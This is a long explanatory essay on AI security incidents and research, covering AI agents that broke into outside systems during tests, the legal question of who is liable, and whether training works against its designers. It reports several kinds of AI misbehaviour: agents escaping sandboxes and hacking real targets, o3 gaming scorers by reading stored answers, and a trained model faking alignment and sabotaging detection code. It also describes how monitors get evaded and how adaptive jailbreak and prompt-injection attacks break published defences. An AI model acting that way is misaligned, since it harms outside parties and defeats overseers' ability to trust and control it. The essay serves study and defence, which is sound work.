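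Those safeguards reflect the human-attacker view, since they look for people asking for help with an attack. But they failed because the defenders' questions looked like an attacker's, and they would have hindered the defenders just as much if a criminal had been responsible. Lee advises every organisation to have its own model ready before it needs one.

### What worked anyway

The defences that helped most didn't depend on knowing who the intruder was. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to pick out real warnings from routine ones, flagged a pattern of suspicious activity. Its staff then closed the entry point, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. By the time OpenAI got in touch about the credentials it had found, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

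An alarm at AISI went off because data was leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from, and AISI shut down every run within about an hour. Its agents had never broken out of the machines that isolated them from the rest of its systems. Outside the institute, the maintainer's refusal and the caution of a member of the public, who opened a suspicious file only in an isolated environment, prevented the worst harm. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended more on alert people than on any technical barrier.

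Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three victims of its models, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The models got in through weaknesses as basic as poor passwords. Isolation also failed at OpenAI, because the agents found previously unknown flaws in the barrier. OpenAI concluded that least privilege, separation and strong authentication matter as much as ever, but that none of them is enough alone.

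The evidence for limiting what credentials can do comes mostly from failures to limit them. The SANS summary lists over-privileged accounts and old credentials among the weaknesses that the models exploited. It also recommends planting canaries and honey tokens, which are fake files and passwords that raise an alarm when used. No honest user would touch them, so they work equally well against a spy, a bored employee and an agent looking for test answers.

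OpenAI's tests suggest that ordinary safeguards would have made a large difference. When it repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That monitoring already covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not the tests where OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' restraint.

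### Intent and the law

A break-in that nobody intended would be hard to prosecute under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American law on hacking, which punishes a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without permission. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins explains that hacking a website is a crime only if the culprit does it knowingly.

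Schneier asked why OpenAI wasn't facing charges, and how the case differed from the Morris worm of 1988, which was "also an experiment that escaped the lab". The difference is that Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI meant its models to attack targets inside a test.

Some lawyers think the law could still apply to the company. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, point to a clause about people who intentionally access a computer without permission and "recklessly" cause damage by doing so. They write that a prosecutor could argue it was reckless to run a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside. They cite Morris to show that a program's creator can be guilty of what it does without further direction. They also cite a case in which a court let a claim against Porsche go ahead over a remote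 software update that unintentionally damaged a car.

In both cases, however, the defendant had meant to reach the machines. Laurie Voss, a software developer who isn't a lawyer, objects in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* that recklessness in that clause applies to the damage, and the access must still be intentional. The wording that Cohen and colleagues quote supports this. Voss concludes that "There is nobody to charge", because the model isn't a legal person and nobody at OpenAI intended the access.

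Voss also thinks this can't be right. If somebody builds a bot, tells it to make as much money as possible, and it robs a bank, there must surely be a crime. But the existing rules for blaming one party for another's act don't quite fit. A man who sets his dog on a neighbour is responsible for the bite because he wanted it, but the bot's builder may not have wanted a robbery. An employer is liable for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, but a bot isn't an employee.

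The closest criminal precedent seldo found was the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed by a self-driving Uber test car. Prosecutors charged the safety driver and not the company, but at OpenAI no one was in a comparable role.

A court has since ruled on a related question in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose AI agent helps people use websites. As Ropes & Gray (2026) explains, the court held that, on the facts before it, the user rather than the tool accesses the site. This is close to the old assumption that a program acts with its user's authority. If another court applied the same reasoning to OpenAI, it might treat the company as the user of its own models, and so as the party that entered Hugging Face's systems. That would not establish that OpenAI intended to enter them.

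British law has the same gap. Mishcon de Reya notes that the main offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to gain unauthorised access, and asks whether releasing a dangerous system recklessly or negligently should also be a crime. The firm published its analysis on 23 July, five days before AISI discovered that its own agents were targeting strangers.

Civil law is better suited to harm that nobody intended. According to legal experts in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, lawsuits would probably depend on negligence, meaning whether the developer took precautions against harm it could have foreseen. Each new incident makes the next one easier to foresee, and seldo reports that there were signs even before July. A May paper on ExploitGym, whose authors included OpenAI staff, recorded that GPT-5.5 retrieved the hidden answers to 210 tasks, but only 120 counted because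 it had solved the other 90 through flaws it wasn't supposed to use. Using the wrong flaw in a test is very different from breaking into another company, but it shows that these models don't keep to the methods their testers intended.

Since January, California law has also barred defendants in civil cases from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. Gabriel Weil, a University of Houston law professor whom seldo cites, would go further and make developers pay for such harm however careful they were, as companies that use explosives already must. He would also require developers to carry insurance once they start using a model internally. The main OpenAI model involved was a research prototype that the company never planned to release, so rules that apply only when a product goes on sale would not have covered it.

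State officials have mostly questioned whether OpenAI was careful enough, not what it intended. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reported that 15 attorneys general told OpenAI in early August to preserve its records. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena under consumer-protection law. It called the incident an "AI lab leak", comparing it to a virus that escapes a laboratory through someone's carelessness.

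In *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, Baker (2026) reported another subpoena on 2 November. California sued OpenAI two weeks later. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says a lack of safeguards led to the break-in, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

People who hold the human-attacker view worry that talk of rogue AI lets companies escape responsibility. These cases suggest that it doesn't have to, because officials are pursuing OpenAI for what it failed to prevent, without having to prove that it attacked anybody or that its models had motives.

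### Records that separate the decisions

Better records could settle most of the factual disputes. An incident report usually has one space for the attacker, which combines several questions. Investigators could record separately who was running the system, who set its goal, who chose the target, who approved the methods, and whether anybody intended the access. For the espionage group that Anthropic caught in 2025, they would list a person under the goal and the intent, and the model under many of the methods. For Hugging Face, they would list people only as running the system and setting its goal.

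The record should also include the agent's instructions and whatever evidence it had about where it was. Schneier could judge AISI's case because AISI had published the instructions, which he said OpenAI and Anthropic had not done. AISI still can't say when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and the remedy depends on this. If a model believes it is in a simulation, the remedy may be a clearer description of the test, but a model that knows its target is real and continues needs different training or tighter limits.

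Anthropic thinks its models would probably never have gone onto the internet if the instructions had stated which systems were in scope. Testers could test this by experiment, giving the same models the same tasks with and without such a statement, on a closed copy of the internet, and including some tasks that have no solution. If a clear boundary removed nearly all the intrusions, Ciaran Martin's account would be mostly right. If a fair number of agents read the boundary and crossed it, as some of OpenAI's appear to have done, the case for listing the model itself as a threat would be much stronger.

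Most of what is known about these incidents comes from the organisations that caused them. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations into the root causes of such misbehaviour. METR's own inquiry with Redwood Research was unpaid and had access to the agents' reasoning, but the agreement with OpenAI limited it to how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in connection with the attack. It excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response. Nearly all the data came from a single week, although agents had been using message boards since May.

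## Whether training works against its designers

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face for the sake of a test score, and models learn to seek high scores during training. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights so that its output does better on some measure. This makes training a kind of search, and Yudkowsky argued that a strong search tends to find a designer's mistakes. Developers have a lot to learn from computer security if training behaves like an opponent, though Quintin Pope has argued in detail that it doesn't.

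### Pope's objection

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope (2023) says the security mindset assumes that intuitions from computer security predict well which alignment research will be difficult or valuable. He doubts that they do, partly because machine learning tolerates interference that would ruin a secure system or a rocket.

| What people can do to a learned model | Pope's comparison |
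|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring layers of the network, with little loss of performance | Swapping steps in a cryptographic protocol, which usually produces nonsense or a security hole |
| Record how the weights change as a model learns a task, then add that change to a model to give it the skill, or subtract it to weaken the skill | Adding and removing parts of a cryptosystem at random, which eventually lets somebody break it |
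| Join parts of different models without retraining them | Starting to encrypt a message with one algorithm and switching to another halfway |
| Double the size of the model or its training data, and change nothing else | Doubling a rocket's fuel tanks, which makes it explode |

Password storage shows how fragile a secure design can be. A well-designed system adds a salt to each password before hashing it. The salt is random text that gives two people with the same password different hashes. A salt added after hashing is almost useless. Pope distrusts intuitions about machine learning borrowed from any other field. He thinks machine learning is as strange as quantum mechanics, where comparisons with bouncing balls also mislead people.

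Pope's other reason is that nobody is trying to defeat the designer. A defence that blocks 99 percent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But if a training technique produces an AI with acceptable values 99 percent of the time, how training works won't change to make the technique less effective. He considers such a technique very close to a full solution.

He accepts that users attack finished models, but points out that the pressure then comes from the users. ChatGPT doesn't steer an ordinary conversation towards a request that would make it break its own rules. He also doesn't think good values require resisting every possible pressure, since enough pain or hunger could make anyone act badly. He cares more about whether a person or an AI seeks out such situations or avoids them.

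A bad enough failure would create an adversary, the misaligned AI. But until that AI exists, it can't interfere with the people trying to avoid building it. Pope wants them to concentrate on methods that don't produce hostile systems. Yudkowsky wants that too, as Pope acknowledges, but thinks it is much harder.

### What his critics replied

One reader answered that Yudkowsky's comparison with rockets was about alignment, not capability. A rocket won't reach the moon if someone doubles the thrust of one manoeuvre, even if every engine works. All the examples in the table concern whether a model can still do its job. A model with two layers swapped may still write good code, but that is little evidence of whether it writes the code its user wanted. The examples would be more convincing if somebody made the same changes and found the model just as honest as before.

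Another critic thought computer security differs from ordinary software engineering because the system is "thinking back". AI is meant to be intelligent, so designers should ask what happens to any alignment proposal when the AI thinks about it. A method that works only because the model hasn't considered it may fail on a more capable model.

Pope replied that the laws governing training do not reason against an AI's designers. He wrote that a misaligned AI would, and that the security mindset would then be appropriate. The critic agreed with both points but drew a different conclusion. The critic described training as a neutral search for a program that scores well on the measure and data its designers supply. The critic argued that designers need the security mindset when they choose these, because their choices determine whether the program becomes an opponent, and the critic thought most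 choices would produce one.

Pope thought researchers had already made enormous progress on choosing well, mainly by starting from large models pretrained on a great deal of text. His example was the language model RoBERTa. When a set of examples fitted more than one rule, RoBERTa relied on superficial shortcuts if it had little pretraining, but with more it tended to use the grammatical rule the researchers had in mind.

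A reader who sided with Pope added that security people have a reason to exaggerate, because someone who lists every conceivable failure gets credit for the few that happen while everyone forgets the rest.

### Three different claims

The argument becomes clearer if three claims are kept apart:

1. Training is hostile. It responds to its designers' safeguards as a burglar responds to a locked door.
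2. Training exploits flaws in its objective without hostility. It strengthens whatever scores well, and sometimes cheating scores well.
3. Training can produce a hostile system, which has aims its designers would reject and acts to protect them.

Pope and his critics agreed that training is not itself hostile but could produce a hostile system, and they differed on how likely that was. Most of the experiments concern reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward without being hostile.

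### How a flawed score spreads cheating

Suppose a developer trains a model to write programs and scores each attempt by how many of ten tests it passes. Honest attempts pass five on average. One attempt in a hundred skips the work and edits the test file so that all ten report success. After each round, training makes each kind of attempt more or less common in proportion to its score.

A cheat scores twice as much as an honest attempt, so the ratio of cheats to honest attempts starts at 1 to 99 and doubles every round. After *n* rounds, cheats make up 2^*n* / (2^*n* + 99) of all attempts.

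| Round | Share of attempts that cheat | Average score | Tests the programs would really pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5.05 | 4.95 |
| 3 | 7% | 5.37 | 4.63 |
| 5 | 24% | 6.22 | 3.78 |
| 7 | 56% | 7.82 | 2.18 |
| 10 | 91% | 9.56 | 0.44 |

A developer who watches only the average score sees steady progress while the programs become useless. Real training is less mechanical than this. Honest attempts usually improve as well, and if they eventually passed all ten tests, cheating would have no advantage and would stop spreading. Selection of this kind also can't strengthen a cheat until the model tries it, whereas a burglar can plan a route that nobody has used before.

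Suppose the developer adds a monitor that gives any cheat it detects a score of zero. The monitor catches nine in ten of the crude edits, so these average one point and soon disappear. But one attempt in 10,000 uses a subtler cheat, which the monitor catches only one time in ten. Subtle cheats average nine points, compared with five for honest work, and after 16 rounds they make up about 55 percent of all attempts.

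The monitor has failed much as it would against a burglar who had studied it, even though this process involves no awareness of the monitor. This weakens Pope's argument about the 99 percent. He is right that a technique doesn't become less effective just because somebody used it once. But if developers repeatedly score a model against the same detector, they select for whatever the detector misses, so their own procedure produces the adaptation.

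### Measurements on a real model

In June 2025 METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reported this kind of cheating in o3, then one of OpenAI's most capable models. METR had tested o3 on programming and AI research before its release. One task was to write a very fast program for a graphics chip. The scorer had already calculated the correct answer to check the result against, so o3 wrote code that searched the computer's memory for that answer and returned it. The code also disabled a step the scorer needed for accurate timing, so the program appeared to take almost no time.

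On HCAST, the larger of METR's two sets of tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, it cheated more than 43 times as often, which implies about 30 percent of runs, and on one task it cheated every time. METR suspects that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program there, though those tasks may also have been harder.

The true rates may be higher. METR looked for cheating by examining suspiciously high scores and by having another AI model read the records. People then checked what these methods flagged. When METR compared the two methods on runs by an older model, both found the same two cases, the AI model alone found two others, and the score check alone found one.

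o3 often understood that it was cheating. After it produced its plan for the graphics-chip task, METR asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably claimed that its actions were what the user wanted. METR also added instructions to one task, in four different wordings, and ran the model 20 times with each. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts, although it could probably tell that the story was contrived.

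METR knows of only one human tester who cheated in this way, although testers earned more for better scores. They also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did that.

These results are good evidence that training exploits flaws in its objective. METR's tests gave o3 no reward, so it had presumably learned to cheat during training and kept doing so. The results also show that Pope's answer about RoBERTa is incomplete. Large models have indeed become good at working out what their designers mean, but o3 cheated even though it understood what they meant.

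The results are much weaker evidence that training produced a hostile system. o3 described its cheating openly, and the programs it wrote usually failed in obvious ways. In a pilot project, OpenAI ran METR's detector over the private reasoning behind 2,752 earlier answers and gave METR 25 examples to read. The reasoning closely matched what the model wrote in its answers. METR called the behaviour relatively benign but worried that training might later reward models for hiding it.

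### From cheating to sabotage

In November 2025 MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, an Anthropic study of whether learning to cheat could lead a model to worse behaviour. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The researchers took a model that had finished its basic training on text, told it about ways to cheat on programming tests, and then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own RL that they knew allowed such cheating. For example, a program could quit before the tests ran and return the code that means success.

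The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to programming scores, though nobody had trained it to. It cooperated with people who had criminal plans, and it pretended to share its developers' aims while reasoning about harmful ones. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of runs. The result resembles the insecure code experiment that Singhal cites, except that here the model learned the bad behavior from tasks a company had used in real training.

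The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training, using chatbot-style questions. Afterwards it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so someone who tested it only by chatting would have missed the misbehavior.

Of the experiments described here, this one best supports the claim that training can produce a hostile system. It shows that a company's own training tasks can contribute to one, but not how often that happens, because the researchers chose vulnerable tasks and told the model how to exploit them.

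The researchers also tried adding a line to the model's instructions during training saying that cheating was acceptable, a method they call inoculation prompting. The model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent. Their explanation is that models learn from human writing to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and the permission breaks the association. Exploiting a flaw in the score therefore doesn't make a model hostile by itself, because the effect also depends on what the model has learned to associate with cheating.

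### How far developers can prevent it

MacDiarmid and colleagues found two other remedies, which were preventing the model from cheating and making the safety training more varied. METR recommends fixing the scoring program whenever someone finds a cheat, rather than punishing the model. In the programming example, the developer could store the test file where the model can't alter it. Trying to edit the file would then earn nothing, so an attempt that was harder to detect would have no advantage over a crude one.

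Like elspood's preferred remedy, this removes a whole class of mistakes, but it depends on finding the flaws, which becomes harder as the tasks become more difficult. METR found that recognising a cheat could require a close reading of the code and familiarity with the problem. It was also sometimes unclear what counted as cheating. On one task, o3 often tried to read stored answers from the computer, although none were there, and METR decided to call this reward hacking.

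Developers have become more cautious since the summer's break-ins, including those that Anthropic found in its own tests. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both companies temporarily halted some reinforcement learning. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic paused the riskier training tasks for several weeks while it built a classifier, a program that flags suspicious behaviour. It modified the classifier so that training would not encourage models to evade it. Anthropic's engineers can therefore take the same precaution they would take against a hostile person without believing that training is hostile.

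### Evidence for optimism

Anthropic's more recent models behave much better in at least one test. The test gives a model tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit which files and networks the model can reach. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1 percent, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

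A lack of ability doesn't explain the drop. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity work, and in another test the model rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 known software flaws. If stronger models inevitably exploited more of the mistakes in their surroundings, the rate should have risen. This supports Pope's view that developers can shape what a model does with its abilities.

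*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which something outside a weakened sandbox would help the model finish a routine job. Recent Claude models still reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they go on to misbehave far less often than earlier ones. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, cut the rate of reaching outside by up to 96 percent. The year before, instructions had barely affected o3's cheating. The tests measure different behaviour in different models, so they don't establish a trend, but the contrast is encouraging.

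But models often suspect they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic hasn't estimated how much this suspicion changes the models' behaviour.

Anthropic monitored the ordinary work of Mythos 5.1, the model released between the two, and found violations in fewer than 0.01 percent of its responses. The violations were attempts to complete the user's task and did not serve "any independent goal". Anthropic found no deliberate underperformance or long-running deception, although an outside tester saw the model use a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. This pattern fits a model that cuts corners better than one protecting its own aims. But a hostile system would try to avoid detection, so monitoring could miss its violations.

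Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, judges it "very unlikely" that the models it covers have severe, unnoticed misalignment that is present in most situations. It bases this judgment on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers designed training to go wrong, a review of the training the models received, and tests of the models themselves. Anthropic thinks the evidence from the experiments and the training review makes such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". The report also warns that a model's tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

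Four arguments are stronger than one only if they can fail independently. Experience with earlier models, for instance, is reassuring only if the tests would have exposed a problem in them, so a weakness in the tests would undermine both the argument from experience and the argument from testing. Anthropic is also judging its own products. Still, by setting out its reasons, the company gives critics specific claims to challenge.

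### What would change people's minds

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that people who predict disaster from AI don't say what evidence could prove them wrong. They criticize a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which they say should be full of evidence but isn't. They have a stake in the dispute, since critics accuse their company of endangering the world, but it is fair to ask both sides what evidence they would accept against their views.

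Pope's optimism would be hard to maintain if a developer found that a model trained in the usual way, without coaching in how to cheat, had acted to stop its developers from changing its aims. It would be harder still if the model's methods changed whenever the developers' safeguards did. A training technique that worked well on smaller models and then failed abruptly on larger ones would also count against him, because he expects success rates to hold.

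Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view should worry less if reward hacking keeps falling as models become more capable, including on flaws that developers planted for the test and never used in training. Mythos 5.2's result is a step in that direction. A low rate on familiar flaws is less informative, because developers may have removed those cheats one at a time, as the organisation that elspood tested did with its filters.

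Developers could also test whether training had removed cheating or just hidden it. They would train a model against one monitor and keep a second, built on different principles, out of training. Suppose both flag 30 percent of attempts at the start. If both flag 3 percent at the end, the model probably cheats less. If the first flags 3 percent and the second still flags 25 percent, training has mostly taught the model to get past the first monitor. This check would work only as long as the developers never trained against the second monitor.

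## Whether defences for learned systems can hold against the worst case

The monitors that developers use to catch cheating in training are often AI models themselves, and so are many of the filters that guard finished products. Nobody wrote their rules line by line, so developers learn how well they work mainly by testing them. Security engineers expect three things of any such defence. It should survive an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and changes the attack in response. People should be able to find, disclose and patch its flaws. The part that everyone has to trust should be small enough to prove correct.

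### What 99 percent is worth

Suppose the building firm buys a filter that stops 99 percent of the emails that would make its assistant do something harmful. If such emails arise only by accident, say ten times a year, one gets through about once a decade. But a fraudster who needs only one success can send 300. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. With a filter that stops 99.9 percent, he needs about 3,000 emails for the same chance, and software can write them for him.

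An attacker's tries are often not independent. If the filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, sending one email 300 times counts as a single try. Some goals are also harder to reach than others, so an attacker who has failed ten times at one goal will probably fail again. But an attacker who learns from his failures improves his chances, and once he finds an email that works, he can reuse it.

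Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, measured how repeated tries affect an attacker's success. They had one language model write requests meant to get another to produce harmful material, with up to ten tries at each of 300 goals. Against a small model called Qwen2.5-7B with no defence, 34 percent of a separate, fixed set of requests succeeded, and the attacking model achieved 74 percent of its goals within ten tries. Ten independent tries at 34 percent each would have reached about 98 percent, so some goals were much harder than others. With the strongest defence, the two success rates fell to 9.7 percent and 45 percent.

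Most of the increase came from persistence. On a sample of 100 goals, an attacker that never saw the undefended model's replies reached 70, and one that read the replies reached 72.

A fixed test can also make two defences look equal when they aren't. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, one defence reminded the model of its safety rules and let through 8 percent of the fixed requests. Another marked the user's text as data and let through 7 percent. When the attacker could try again, the reminder failed on 16 percent of the goals and the marking on 31 percent.

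### Adversarial machine learning

Adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned systems, began with spam. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues at the University of Washington described spam filtering as a game between a filter that learns from examples and a spammer who rewords messages to get past it.

Interest grew after 2013, when researchers showed how easily they could fool neural networks that recognise images. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many proposed defences, describes an example in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk he gave to alignment researchers in about 2024. A leading model identifies a tabby cat in a photograph with 88 percent confidence. After a barely visible change to the pixels, it labels the picture guacamole with 99 percent confidence.

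The attack uses the same mathematics as training. To train a network, developers calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjust the weights to reduce it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the error, and adjusts the pixels to increase it.

Defences for image models should be easy to test, since a program can search for their faults automatically. Carlini points out that nobody can do the same with ordinary compiled software. Yet researchers kept publishing defences that failed. One defence, published at a leading security conference, used a model that classified 92 percent of ordinary images correctly. In the paper's own tests, an attack raised accuracy to 100 percent on the images tested, although an attack is supposed to lower it. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the direction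 of the attack, and accuracy fell to 5 percent.

Some listeners had objected that he singled out weak papers, so he also plotted the results of the best defences, which had improved steadily up to 2020 and then levelled off. By his count, researchers had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on a problem that five-year-olds can solve.

Carlini warned alignment researchers that their problem was harder than defending image models. An image model's defenders can at least state their goal, which is for the model to give the right label. Nobody has a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise, so nobody can fully automate the search for failures. When asked, Carlini agreed that text might be easier to defend than images because there are far fewer possible inputs. But he could check a defence for images in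 two days, and he didn't think anyone knew how to check one for a language model. He told his audience that they were "going to lose" if their work depended on solving this problem first, and advised them to choose problems that didn't.

Carlini also argued for testing against an adversary even when nobody expects an attack, because if someone trying to make a system fail can't do it, chance won't either. The converse doesn't hold, since a filter that a determined fraudster can beat may still be good enough against accidents. The argument also assumes that the tester searches for failures at least as well as whatever the system will face. That assumption is reasonable for chance, but less safe for a capable model looking for a way round its own monitor.

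### Twelve defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether 12 published defences for language models had the same weakness. Several of the 14 researchers were from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For most of the defences, their designers had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The designers had usually tested them on a fixed list of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack software that ignored how the defence worked.

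The researchers instead made attacks in a loop, using the scores of earlier attempts to choose the next. They had four methods. The first used the model's internal calculations, as attacks on image models do. The second trained another language model to write attacks, and the third had a language model vary the most promising attempts so far. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 people. For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to succeed.

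| Kind of defence | How it should work | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Extra wording reminds the model of its task or marks which text to trust | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training | Developers train the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| Filters | A separate model looks for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the rest |
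| Hidden checks | The defender runs a test that the attacker shouldn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed every time; MELON failed in 76% of cases, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

The figures come from different tasks, so they don't show which defence is strongest. The attackers also had advantages that a fraudster writing to the building firm would lack. They had large computing budgets and, when attacking a filter, could see its confidence score for each verdict. Security researchers give attackers such advantages because a defence that works only while its design is secret may fail once the design leaks. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of protection, since filters stop unskilled attackers.

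On a selection of cases, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while at least one human contestant succeeded in every case. The researchers concluded that surviving a test does not prove a defence secure, much as Anderson had said about tiger teams in 1972.

Some later papers have applied this lesson. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested three of the same defences and found that attacks which rarely worked when drawn from a fixed list succeeded up to 50 percent of the time when they could adapt. *RAISED* (2026) proposes a new defence and reports trying to break it with adaptive attacks, but the attacking software never came close enough to success to learn anything. The paper claims only that the defence resists fixed attacks, and doesn't count the failed adaptive attacks as evidence that it is robust.

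The newest models are much harder to fool. People in one public contest had found prompt injections that worked on leading models, but by autumn 2026 the contest's attacks succeeded less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind asked whether this meant the problem was solved. They built a swarm of 16 AI agents that shared notes and had 320 tries at each of 100 cases. In one case, a user asks for a tutoring session, and the swarm has to make the model record health readings instead.

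Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model, withstood the swarm in 87 percent of cases after 150 tries and in 66 percent after 320. If every try had had the same chance of success, it would have withstood the swarm in about 74 percent of cases after 320, so the agents probably improved with practice. The attacking agents in this test also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. Agents running on three weaker Gemini models never succeeded against it within 150 tries. A robustness figure therefore means little without the strength of the attacker and the number of tries.

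Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's protections around its models. They also chose goals that were often harmless, which gave the models fewer signs of an attack. The finished product should do better than these figures, but the tests show that future software may still break a model that withstands today's human attackers.

### Red teams and their reports

AI companies call this kind of testing red teaming, after the security exercises that grew out of the tiger teams. Khlaaf considers it closer to stress testing, but Leal (2025) argues in *Security methods, safety goals* that it belongs to the security tradition, because testers start from who might attack and why, try known methods at scale, and pass the results to people who can fix the problems. Leal, who runs such tests, set up 24 models as company chatbots with identical safeguards. He could exploit all of them, at rates from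 a few percent to well over 60 percent.

Leal wants companies to judge the results by how much harm, such as fraud or leaked data, they prevent, not just by how many attacks they block. This combines the security engineer's method with the safety engineer's goal. The advice is sensible for the building firm, where ten successful attempts to make the assistant swear matter less than one that changes a bank account number.

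Security red teams and AI red teams leave their clients with different things to fix. If a security team gets in through a server with a weak password, the company can change the password. An AI red team may report only the texts that worked and the share of attempts that succeeded. When Bayoumi and colleagues took attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen and tried each once on Llama behind the same defence, only 7 percent worked. They also repeated an experiment on 100 goals, changing only the random numbers. The totals stayed the same, but about a quarter of the individual results changed. If a developer replays an old attack after a repair and it fails, the failure may therefore be due to chance rather than the repair.

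### PHP and the race to patch

A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells the people responsible for it privately. They prepare a patch, and everyone publishes on an agreed date, so that users can protect themselves before attackers learn the details.

In October 2026 this process came under strain over PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, which went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In early August 2026 Calif, a security company, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to develop an attack that could take control of computers running PHP. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) recounts how a small group kept the attack secret for about ten weeks while changing some 200 files and adding more than 10,000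 lines of code.

News of the flaws leaked on Tuesday 20 October, when their reference numbers appeared on forums and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. The next morning the software company Chainguard released copies of PHP that already contained the fix. PHP's maintainers published their patches the same day.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October and reports that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out. Chainguard's chief executive said that reports of attacks had justified his company's early release, but *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (ericlbarnes, 2026) argues that those reports don't hold up. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes website operators spending the day working out whether they used PHP, where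 to get the fix, and how to tell whether they had installed it.

A patch helps attackers as well as defenders, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong. Turning that knowledge into a working attack used to take an expert's time. An AI model that can exploit a bug people had given up trying to exploit can probably also work backwards from a patch to an attack, leaving website owners hours to install the patch instead of days or weeks.

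The PHP case doesn't prove that attackers used AI in this way. *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that a security firm saw attacks on the day of the patches but didn't identify the attackers, and that the leaks had given everyone a head start. The case does show that "too hard to exploit" is no longer a safe reason to leave a bug unfixed. Yudkowsky's fictional security professional, Coral, would have fixed these bugs in 2024, because her rule was to repair faults even when they looked harmless.

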